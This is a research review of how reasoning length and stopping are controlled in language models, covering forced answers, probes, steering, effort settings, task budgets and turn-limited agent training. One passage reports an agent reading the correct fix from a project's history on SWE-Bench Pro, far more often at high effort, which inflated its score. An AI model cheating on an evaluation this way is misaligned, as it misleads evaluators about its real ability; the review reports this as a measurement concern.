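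Some models need a forced cutoff. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model with the thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, which never closed their reasoning on a noticeable share of prompts, so the evaluators had to end it at 32,000 tokens. Larger models in the same families stopped much more reliably, and the evaluators suspect that the small ones had too little reinforcement learning on their own responses. If they are right, models may learn to finish their reasoning through some amount of reinforcement learning.

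### Forcing the base model to answer

Zavidnyi and colleagues also used Qwen3.5-4B as the base model in most of their experiments. When it reached a budget without answering, they forced it to answer by closing its reasoning, inserting the start of an answer and allowing 120 more tokens on AIME problems, 16 on science questions and 1,024 on coding tasks. The table compares the base model's accuracy, in percent, with and without forcing, at the same total number of tokens.

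| Test | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, ordinary | 0.6 | 5.6 | 34.4 | 65.0 |
| AIME, forced answer | 9.4 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 69.4 |
| Science, ordinary | 4.0 | 31.3 | 69.5 | 78.1 |
| Science, forced answer | 60.3 | 66.8 | 75.8 | 77.3 |
| Coding, ordinary | 5.3 | 19.6 | 28.8 | 42.7 |
| Coding, forced answer | 19.8 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 48.4 |

On science questions, forcing an answer at 4,000 tokens raised accuracy by 56.2 points. Blind guessing could explain about 24 of those points, because the questions have four options and the base model leaves 96% of them unfinished at this budget. The other 32 points suggest that the model often had a usable answer and kept going. But it may not have needed 4,000 tokens to find that answer, since it could probably answer some of the questions without any reasoning. Forcing an answer at the start would show how many.

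On AIME problems, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, guessing almost never works, and forcing the base model to answer at 4,000 tokens added only 8.9 points. Training under a 4,000-token cap added 34.8 points at the same budget, so learning to stop and answer would account for only about a quarter of that gain. The rest must come from better use of the first 4,000 tokens. On science questions, forcing the base model to answer at 4,000 tokens came within about 9 points of the trained model's score with 64,000.

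Other measurements suggest that models often continue after finding the answer. *DyCon* (2026) used a language model to find the first reasoning step that contains the correct answer. The median position of that step was 33% of the way through the reasoning for QwQ-32B and 43% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. A correct answer may first appear as one candidate among several, though, so the model may still need some of the later steps to settle on it. *Stop Spinning Wheels* (2025) reports that models typically produce correct answers before a final stage of reasoning that wastes tokens and can turn into an endless loop.

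Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) make a much stronger claim in *Token Budget Saturation*, that the answer is effectively settled within the first 256 tokens of reasoning. They forced DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on a larger model's reasoning, to stop reasoning at limits ranging from 256 to 4,096 tokens. On grade-school problems and MATH-500, 256 tokens were enough to reach 95% of the accuracy the model had without a forced stop.

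Their setup doesn't support that conclusion. The limit applied only to the reasoning section, while the whole response could run to 10,000 tokens, so the model could keep reasoning in its answer. The 16-token window that Zavidnyi and colleagues used on science questions largely prevents this. Accuracy without forcing was also surprisingly low, at 62.5% on a sample of MATH-500 problems. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.2% for the same model on that test. Something in the setup probably hid much of the benefit of longer reasoning, perhaps the way the software chose tokens or extracted answers.

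### Making a capped model continue

To test whether accuracy fell only because the model stopped early, Zavidnyi and colleagues also forced the model trained at 4,000 tokens to continue. They deleted the final answer and the end-of-reasoning token from each response, added "Wait", and let the model resume. They did this up to four times per response, under a limit of 64,000 tokens.

Responses became about 2,600 tokens longer on average. At 64,000 tokens, accuracy did not change on AIME problems but rose by 2.7 points on science and 5.0 on coding. Zavidnyi and colleagues infer that training compressed the reasoning itself, rather than only teaching the model to stop early.

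The forced-answer results support the first half of that inference. When cut off at 4,000 tokens and forced to answer, the base model solves far fewer AIME problems than the trained model does within that limit, so the trained model's reasoning must have changed. There is weaker evidence that it can no longer reason productively at greater length.

One difficulty is that the intervention added little length to the responses. It added 2,600 tokens to an average of about 5,000, for a total of roughly 7,600, while the base model averages 27,300. The base model earns half of its AIME score between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, a range the forced responses probably seldom reached. If the software used all four insertions, the model ended its reasoning again after about 650 tokens each time. The stopping habit therefore persisted, although the intervention was meant to remove it so that the model's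 underlying ability could be measured.

The word "Wait" is also added after reasoning that already contains an answer, so it may prompt a quick check of that answer when the problem calls for a new approach. The comparison also has no run that forces the base model to continue after it finishes. If "Wait" didn't help the base model either, its failure to help the trained model would be weak evidence about the effect of the cap.

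*Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) partly answers the objection that "Wait" is a crude tool by training a special token to replace it. The learned token improved accuracy more than "Wait" did where "Wait" helped, but it gave no statistically significant improvement where "Wait" did not help. A badly chosen word is therefore probably not the main problem. Both methods intervene at the same point, after the model has finished.

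Setlur and colleagues compared forced continuation with learned continuation. Their e3 model, which was trained to keep trying, gained substantially more from a larger token budget with no forcing than budget forcing gained from two to eight insertions of "Wait". A model that continues because its last attempt failed a check has evidence that it needs a different approach, which a model forced past its answer may lack. So a capped model may retain the ability to use extra tokens even though inserting "Wait" doesn't bring it out.

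A better test would give the trained model the first 16,000 tokens of the base model's unfinished reasoning on a hard problem. If the trained model reached the right answer about as often as the base model does from the same point, it would have kept the ability to use long reasoning and lost only the tendency to produce it.

### Predicting length from activations

As a model processes a token, each of its layers computes a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a formula that predicts some quantity from a weighted sum of these numbers. Researchers fit the weights on some responses and test the formula on others. If the formula predicts well, the activations contain information about that quantity, although the model may not use that information.

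Sheng and colleagues studied about six openly available reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, mostly distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on competition mathematics. They used the activations at the token that opens the reasoning, before the model had written anything, to predict how many tokens of reasoning would follow. The correlation between predicted and actual length exceeded 0.8 across model sizes. They interpret this as planning, but the probe might instead be detecting how difficult the problem looks, which would predict length even if the model planned nothing.

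*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such a probe adds to simpler predictors, mainly using three general-purpose models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, always guessing the median response length gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. A formula based on the prompt's length and wording reduced the error to 50.5, and a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt reduced it to 42.3. No predictor that uses only the prompt can be perfect, because the model's responses to the same prompt vary in length. Ten responses to the same prompt typically differed from their usual length by about 35 tokens, so the probe came fairly close to the lowest error possible.

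They also trained probes to predict the number of tokens left at every point in the response. For Llama on the same problems, these predictions were off by an average of 36.6 tokens, compared with 44.0 for counting down from the initial prediction. The activations must therefore gain information about the remaining length as the response develops.

The predicted remaining length can also rise. The word "Wait" occurred 55 times in 1,287 responses from Qwen3-4B, and the prediction jumped by an average of 73 tokens at those points. It fell by 0.7 tokens at comparable positions elsewhere. The model's internal state may have reflected that more work was coming, or the probe may simply have given a large weight to the word "Wait". Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

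*Fuel Gauge* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) predicts the fraction of the reasoning that remains instead of predicting a token count directly. A tiny network estimates this fraction, which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, from the activations of the last eight tokens. An estimate of 0.8 after 1,000 tokens implies that a fifth of the reasoning is done, so the predicted total is 5,000 tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, the prediction error was less than half that of the paper's baseline.

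Predicting whether reasoning will end at all is harder. Oladri and colleagues found that their model was still reasoning at 10,000 tokens in 43.5% of its AIME responses, and they tried to identify these responses from activations in the first 300 tokens. They measured the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen response that finishes above one that doesn't, where guessing would score 0.5. The best of 28 layers scored 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.08. They also flipped scores below 0.5 to the same distance above it, which makes even a useless probe look slightly better than guessing. The probe's advantage over simple features of the text was not statistically significant. This evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the model encodes early on whether it will finish.

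### Changing length by changing activations

Steering tests whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. Researchers add a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's activations as it writes and measure what changes.

Sheng and colleagues built their vector from problem difficulty. They averaged the activations for each harder level of problems, subtracted the average for the easiest level, and took the mean of the differences. They added this vector at strengths between −0.2 and 0.2. Negative strengths progressively shortened the reasoning and usually lowered accuracy, while the length of the final answer stayed the same. Moderate positive strengths lengthened the reasoning and raised average accuracy on three mathematics tests by 0.5 to 2.4 points, depending on the model. Stronger steering brought no further gain and sometimes did harm.

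The vector worked at least partly through the end-of-reasoning token. It changed that token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, much more than it changed the logits of randomly chosen tokens or of the token that ends the whole response. Adding 0.7 to the logit of a rare token roughly doubles its probability. If the chance of ending the reasoning were the same at every step, doubling it would halve the average reasoning length.

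In an unsteered model, the probability of the end-of-reasoning token changes as the reasoning proceeds. *SyncThink* (2026) ranks this token against the rest of the vocabulary at every step. The token drops below 10,000th place while the model restates the problem, then climbs to about 1,000th as the model finds an approach.

Several other experiments made responses longer and shorter by steering. Merzouk and colleagues steered Llama on grade-school problems along the direction their probe had found. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) steered a distilled 7-billion-parameter model with a vector built from a long and a short version of one piece of reasoning. Yang and colleagues adjusted activations to raise or lower the reading on their gauge, and report that reasoning length changed as a result. Together these results are good evidence that some models have an internal signal that influences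 when they stop, though most of it comes from small models working on mathematics.

### Whether a model represents its cap

No published evidence shows that a model represents the cap itself. All the signals described above would also exist in a model that typically reasons for fewer tokens. If training under a cap halved the usual length of a model's reasoning, a probe for remaining tokens would give lower readings and the fuel gauge would fall twice as fast, but neither change would show whether the model represents anything like "the limit is 4,000 tokens".

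The activation studies also did not compare the same model before and after training under a known cap. Merzouk and colleagues excluded every response that reached the length limit because its natural length is unknown. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves out the responses in which a signal about an approaching limit would matter most.

The limited indirect evidence suggests that stopping does not depend on a fixed token count. After Qwen was trained at 4,000 tokens, its responses ran past that length far more often on coding than on science. Merzouk and colleagues trained probes on responses that count up or down to a number, and in 22 comparisons on ordinary language tasks, these probes never beat a constant guess. The length information they read was evidently tied to the kind of task, since a general-purpose token counter might be expected to transfer.

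Zavidnyi and colleagues have published their trained models, so researchers could test this directly, for example by inserting 2,000 tokens of irrelevant text at the start of the reasoning. A model that stops near a certain token position would then write about 2,000 fewer tokens of its own, while a model that learned to reason briefly would write about as much as before.

Steering the capped model toward longer reasoning would address the question that "Wait" left open, because steering acts throughout the reasoning and not only after the model has finished. If responses grew back toward 27,000 tokens and accuracy recovered too, the cap would have changed when the model stops but not its ability to reason at length. If only the length recovered, there would be a much stronger case that training had damaged that ability.

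## Effort settings, adaptive thinking and task budgets in deployed systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from small models whose weights are public. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model or examine its activations, but they can read its documentation, change its settings and measure what it does.

### From numeric budgets to effort levels

Programmers using Anthropic's older Claude models can choose a number of reasoning tokens. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the number must be at least 1,024 and must normally be smaller than the limit on total output. The software writes the number into the prompt. Anthropic calls it a target rather than a strict cap and warns that Claude may stop reasoning well before reaching it. The number is therefore a stated budget, and only the limit on total output is enforced.

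Newer models use adaptive thinking instead, in which Claude decides for each request whether to reason and for how long.

| Claude models | Numeric reasoning budget | Adaptive thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier Claude 4 models | Accepted | Returns an error |
| Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Accepted, but deprecated | Available |
| 4.7 and later, including Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 | Returns an error | Available |

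Claude reasons on every request when given a numeric budget, but with adaptive thinking it may answer an easy question directly. Programmers steer this with the effort setting, which has up to five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. According to Anthropic, Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks at low effort and has no constraint on the length of its reasoning at max. The limit on total output still applies at max.

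The same effort level produces a different amount of reasoning in Claude Sonnet 5.5 than in Sonnet 5, so Anthropic advises programmers to retest the levels. Effort also affects tool calls, the requests by which a model searches the web or runs a program. In long agent prompts, low effort makes Claude Haiku 5.5 more likely to skip a search or stop early. On Claude Fable 5.2, effort barely changes the length of the visible reply.

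When a programmer omits the effort level, the software substitutes a default, which is medium for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 and high for the other models. Claude then behaves exactly as if the programmer had chosen that level. Outsiders therefore can't see how Claude behaves without an effort level, or repeat on Claude the experiments that removed the budget from the prompt. For Seed-OSS, by contrast, a missing budget means no stated limit.

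### Controls from other developers

A keyword in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning: low", sets the effort level of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The company's commercial models offer similar levels. According to Docker, whose agent software connects to them, o1 and o3-mini accept only low, medium and high, while GPT-5.6 and later models also accept "none" and "max". Hidden reasoning counts toward the limit on total output, so a limit meant for a short answer can run out before any visible text appears. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026), which used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 families, notes that the mechanism behind their effort levels is proprietary.

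Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek also offer named effort levels. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on company data tasks, lists low, medium and high for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, which treat a request for extra-high effort as high. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash treats medium as high. A user could therefore compare two equivalent levels, find no difference, and wrongly conclude that the effort setting has no effect.

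| Control | What the model receives | Does software enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, numeric reasoning budget | A number in the prompt | No |
| Claude, effort | A level in the prompt | No |
| Claude, task budget | A running countdown | No |
| gpt-oss, reasoning level | A keyword in the system prompt | No enforcement described |
| OpenAI's commercial models, effort | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
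| Qwen3, thinking budget | A sentence inserted at the cutoff | Yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, effort | Not clear from the levels | Not clear from the levels |

Qwen3's thinking budget is the only control in the table known to be an enforced limit.

### Task budgets

Anthropic's task budgets, which are still in beta, let an agent track how many tokens it has used, which an effort level does not. The programmer sets a total of at least 20,000 tokens for everything Claude does in response to one user message, including reasoning, tool calls, tool results and output. The software then shows Claude a running countdown.

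In Anthropic's example, a programmer gives Claude 100,000 tokens to look for security problems in a software project.

| Step | New tokens | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Claude reasons and calls a tool | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| The tool returns its result | 2,800 | 92,200 |
| Claude reasons and calls another tool | 4,000 | 88,200 |
| The tool returns its result | 1,200 | 87,000 |
| Claude writes its report | 6,000 | 81,000 |

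The programmer's software resends the whole conversation with each request, but the countdown subtracts each piece of text only once.

Claude can continue after the countdown reaches zero. Anthropic calls the budget advisory and says Claude may exceed it to finish an action that would be more disruptive to interrupt. The software instead enforces a separate limit on the output of each request. If that limit were 5,000 tokens in the example, the software would cut off the final report with 82,000 tokens left on the countdown.

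Anthropic writes that Claude uses the countdown to pace itself and finish gracefully, and that adaptive thinking scales down as the budget runs out. If so, when Claude stops depends partly on the stated budget. But Anthropic's guide to task budgets gives no figures for how often Claude overruns, or how its token use changes when the total doubles. In the example, Claude finishes with 81% of its budget left, as it would if it ignored the countdown.

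Anthropic suggests starting with a budget near the 99th percentile of what similar tasks use without a budget. About 99 in 100 tasks would fit within that budget anyway, so staying under it is weak evidence that Claude follows budgets. A better test would give Claude budgets of 20,000, 50,000 and 200,000 tokens on tasks that normally use about 100,000, with a high, fixed output limit. Any programmer can run this test because nothing enforces the task budget.

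Even if Claude works well within a task budget, that would not show how it learned to do so. Claude Opus 4.7 supports task budgets and Opus 4.6 does not. This would make sense if a model needs special training to use the countdown of remaining tokens, but Anthropic does not say whether it does. Outsiders do not know which budgets were used in Claude's training, so they cannot tell whether a budget of 200,000 tokens was among them.

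### What developers disclose about training

The three-sentence section on effort in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that OpenAI trained the models to support three effort levels, that a keyword selects the level, and that higher levels lengthen the average reasoning. It does not mention a cap or a length penalty for any level, or what happens when the prompt contains no keyword.

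*K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open model, describes teaching three effort levels by supervised fine-tuning on examples created with help from gpt-oss-120b. Each level has its own special token that opens the reasoning, so the model apparently cannot reason without an effort level. Response lengths are fairly consistent at low and medium effort but vary widely at high effort, which the report interprets as a sign that the model adjusts to the difficulty of the problem. A model can evidently learn effort levels by imitation, without any reward for length.

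Several newer open models use rewards instead. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, summarize what their developers have disclosed:

- DeepSeek trained specialist models with different length penalties and context windows, then trained DeepSeek-V4 to reproduce their behavior.
- Moonshot AI, which developed Toggle, penalized Kimi K3 for exceeding a token budget set for each problem. In agent tasks, the budget includes the text of tool calls.
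- Thinking Machines Lab gave its model Inkling a continuous effort value during reinforcement learning and charged a cost for every token.

DeepSeek's method comes closest to giving each effort level its own cap. If one specialist learned to be brief because its context window was small, the final model might be just as brief at the corresponding level, even when the user allows many more tokens.

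A penalty per token leads to a different stopping rule. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token subtracts 0.00001. Another 1,000 tokens then subtract 0.01, so they are worth generating only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point. If each token subtracts 0.0001, the threshold is ten points. A model that learned this rule well would write more on problems where further work helps and stop earlier when the penalty is higher. Raising its inference budget would not make it write more, since the penalty per token would be the same. Unused tokens would then be a sign that the model had learned its reward rather than failed to generalize.

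Readers cannot tell from documentation alone which kind of rule a commercial model follows. Companies rarely publish the training caps, and they can change the hidden part of the prompt without telling users, so a difference between two versions of a model could come from either the cap or the prompt. Users can vary the effort level, task budget and output limit on Claude and see how many tokens it spent on reasoning, but they cannot vary the training cap or compare the model with an earlier version trained without one.

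### What higher effort levels change

*Argo-Bench* gives average scores at each effort level.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.6 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.7 | 12.3 | 13.1 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | Same as high |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | Same as high |
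| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21.6 | Same as high | 20.5 | 25.4 |

All the GPT-6 and Claude models with effort levels improved with each increase in effort. Gemini and Qwen did slightly worse at high effort than at medium, although drops of one or two points could easily be chance. The strongest models still improved with extra effort at the highest level tested, but the results don't show whether they would gain from even more.

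Two models did best at medium effort in *PerspectiveGap* (2026), which tests how well models write instructions for other agents. GPT-5.5 passed 53.3% of scenarios at low effort, 63.3% at medium and 53.3% at high. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed none at low, 16.7% at medium and 6.7% at high. The test had only 30 scenarios, so each decline from medium to high amounts to three scenarios. Anthropic warns that max effort can lead Claude Opus 4.7 to overthink some less demanding tasks.

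The benefit of higher effort often depends on how difficult the problem is. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b on 160 problems that require finding the best explanation. High effort raised accuracy from 53.8% to 69.2% on the third that people found hardest, but did not help on the easiest third.

An ideal model would stop early on an easy task at any effort level. Sun and colleagues tested this with eight models, using only the tasks that a model solved at every level. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work in a computer's command line, raising effort from low to xhigh multiplied the average cost of these tasks by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repairs, the cost for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from $0.27 to $1.24, and the average number of calls to the model rose from 14.7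 to 28.4. The effort level therefore changes when the agent stops, even on tasks it could have finished much sooner.

Some of the additional work is checking. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest annotated effort levels, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both levels, the average rose only from 4.3 to 5.5, so checking increased more on tasks the model could pass without the extra checking.

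More effort also gave agents more opportunity to cheat. The original SWE-Bench Pro sometimes left the correct fix in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A score that rises with effort is therefore not always evidence of more productive reasoning.

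A model can also fail tasks at a higher effort level that it solves at a lower one. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh, with eight solved only at high and five only at xhigh. Each agent ran only once per task and level, and in a separate test with four runs, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce, so they are weak evidence that more effort harms performance on particular tasks.

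Agents sometimes stopped later with reasoning turned off. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and running it without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much. Limiting reasoning can thus shift work into additional turns.

Sun and colleagues also asked the models to choose their own effort level from the task description, but this was not consistently better than choosing at random. A better method was to start at the lowest level and retry at the highest if an outside check rejected the result. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%, compared with always using the highest level. The comparison favors the retry method because it gives the model a second attempt when the check detects a failure. These results also don't show that adaptive thinking fails,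 because a model using it can revise its decision as it works.

### Agents with visible and hidden budgets

Agents can use a larger budget by taking more turns, even if each piece of reasoning stays short. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave web search agents separate budgets for searches and page visits. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could not see its budget, on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent searching.

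| Budget for each tool | Searches used | Pages visited | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 10.3 |
| 30 | 13.8 | 1.3 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 14.2 | 1.4 | 12.6 |

Raising the budget from 30 to 100 added less than one search on average. The agent usually stopped because it treated its answer as adequate or was stuck. This looks like fixed stopping behavior, but the experiment did not vary the agent's training, so it cannot show that a training limit caused it.

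Liu and colleagues then showed the agent its used and remaining budget after every tool result. With a budget of 100 uses per tool, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 14.6%. It rose by 1.0 point for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4. They report that accuracy kept rising at larger budgets, where the original agent's accuracy leveled off. Telling the original agent to continue whenever it proposed an answer also helped, but only up to a point.

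The agent that could see its budget also received advice on how to search at different budget levels and an instruction to make the best use of its resources. Some of the gain may come from this advice. A better control would give both agents the same advice and show only one of them the budget numbers.

Hiding the budget can also have the opposite effect. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) allowed agents 120 commands per turn and reported the number used after each one, because without this count agents tended to use the whole budget exploring and submit nothing. This was an observation from setting up the experiment, not a measured comparison. In *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), a coding agent used about 2.3 times as many tokens when its limit rose from 25 steps to 200, but it resolved no more tasks.

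Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, tested more carefully how telling an agent its budget affects it. Their main model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, repaired short programs and was told after each attempt how many hidden tests it had passed. The researchers varied whether software enforced a budget of 1,532 tokens and whether the prompt mentioned it. They also included a control prompt with an unrelated sentence of similar length. Each row covers 544 runs.

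| Budget enforced? | Added sentence | Programs repaired (%) | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5 | 10,088 |
| No | States the budget | 76.5 | 9,281 |
| Yes | None | 53.5 | 630 |
| Yes | Unrelated | 60.7 | 602 |
| Yes | States the budget | 57.9 | 609 |

When the stated budget was not enforced, the agent used six times as many tokens as the prompt allowed. This was 8% fewer than it used when the prompt stated no budget, but the researchers did not test an unrelated sentence without enforcement, so the reduction may have nothing to do with the budget. When the budget was enforced, stating it gave a 4.4-point gain over saying nothing, but an unrelated sentence in its place did at least as well, so the gain is not evidence that knowing the budget helped. A countdown on every turn did not help either. The agent repaired 58.0% of programs with the countdown and 58.7% with a neutral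 message.

This is good evidence against relying on a stated budget to control that agent, but a weaker test of whether agents can learn to use one. The enforced budget allowed only about two attempts, and the agent had no command for giving up. It could end the run early only by sending three replies without code. Liu and colleagues' search agents could stop at any point and had many more decisions to adjust.

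To decide when to stop, an agent needs to know how much budget is left and estimate how much more the task will take. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded agents at work, then showed the same models each partial record and asked them for that estimate. In all four environments, all five models underestimated the budget still needed more often than they overestimated it. On tasks that eventually failed, the models still usually predicted success after 60% of the budget was gone. Stopping when a model declared a task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed attempts and reduced the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models' predictions were therefore of some use in deciding when to stop, though the models often recognized failure late.

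### Agents trained under a turn limit

*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) is a closer parallel to the experiments on training caps. It trained web agents with limits of 5, 10 or 20 steps. The agent trained with 5 steps often stopped prematurely in tests that allowed many more. It was trained only on successful attempts, all of them short, so it learned this without any penalty for running out of steps. The tighter limit also left it with less training data, which may explain part of its poor performance.

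On WebVoyager, a test on real websites, an agent trained with a fixed limit of 30 steps explored aimlessly and succeeded on 45.2% of tasks, compared with 55.8% for the untrained model. An agent trained with a fixed limit of 10 steps reached 59.1%. Raising the limit from 10 to 30 during training gave the best result, 64.8%. The agent trained this way took fewer steps at first, then more as the limit rose.

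*AgentGym-RL* (2025) also raises the turn limit during training, and all the models it tested improved when they had more turns at test time. Agents therefore do not inevitably learn to stop early.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared training with fixed and varied turn limits. One version always trained with the maximum number of turns, while the other trained with limits drawn at random from 10% to 100% of that maximum. The prompts always stated the total and remaining turns truthfully. The table shows the percentage of programming problems that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of eight attempts, with a maximum of ten turns.

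| Training | 25% of the turns | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 43.5 | 47.3 | 48.3 |
| Always the maximum | 29.2 | 48.0 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| Varied limits | 38.1 | 54.3 | 60.5 | 61.2 |

An agent trained with a single turn limit did worse than the untrained model when given only a quarter of the turns, even though the prompt stated the reduced limit. Training with varied limits removed this deficit without lowering the score at the maximum number of turns. The pattern was similar on other tasks and with other training algorithms.

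This fits the earlier argument that a model has little reason to learn from a number that never changes. But training with varied limits may have taught the agent to solve problems in fewer turns, regardless of the limit stated in the prompt. That would also raise scores at every limit, and most at the tightest. Stating a false number of turns while holding the real limit fixed would separate the two explanations. Testing with a limit above the training maximum would show whether the agent can use more turns than it had in training.
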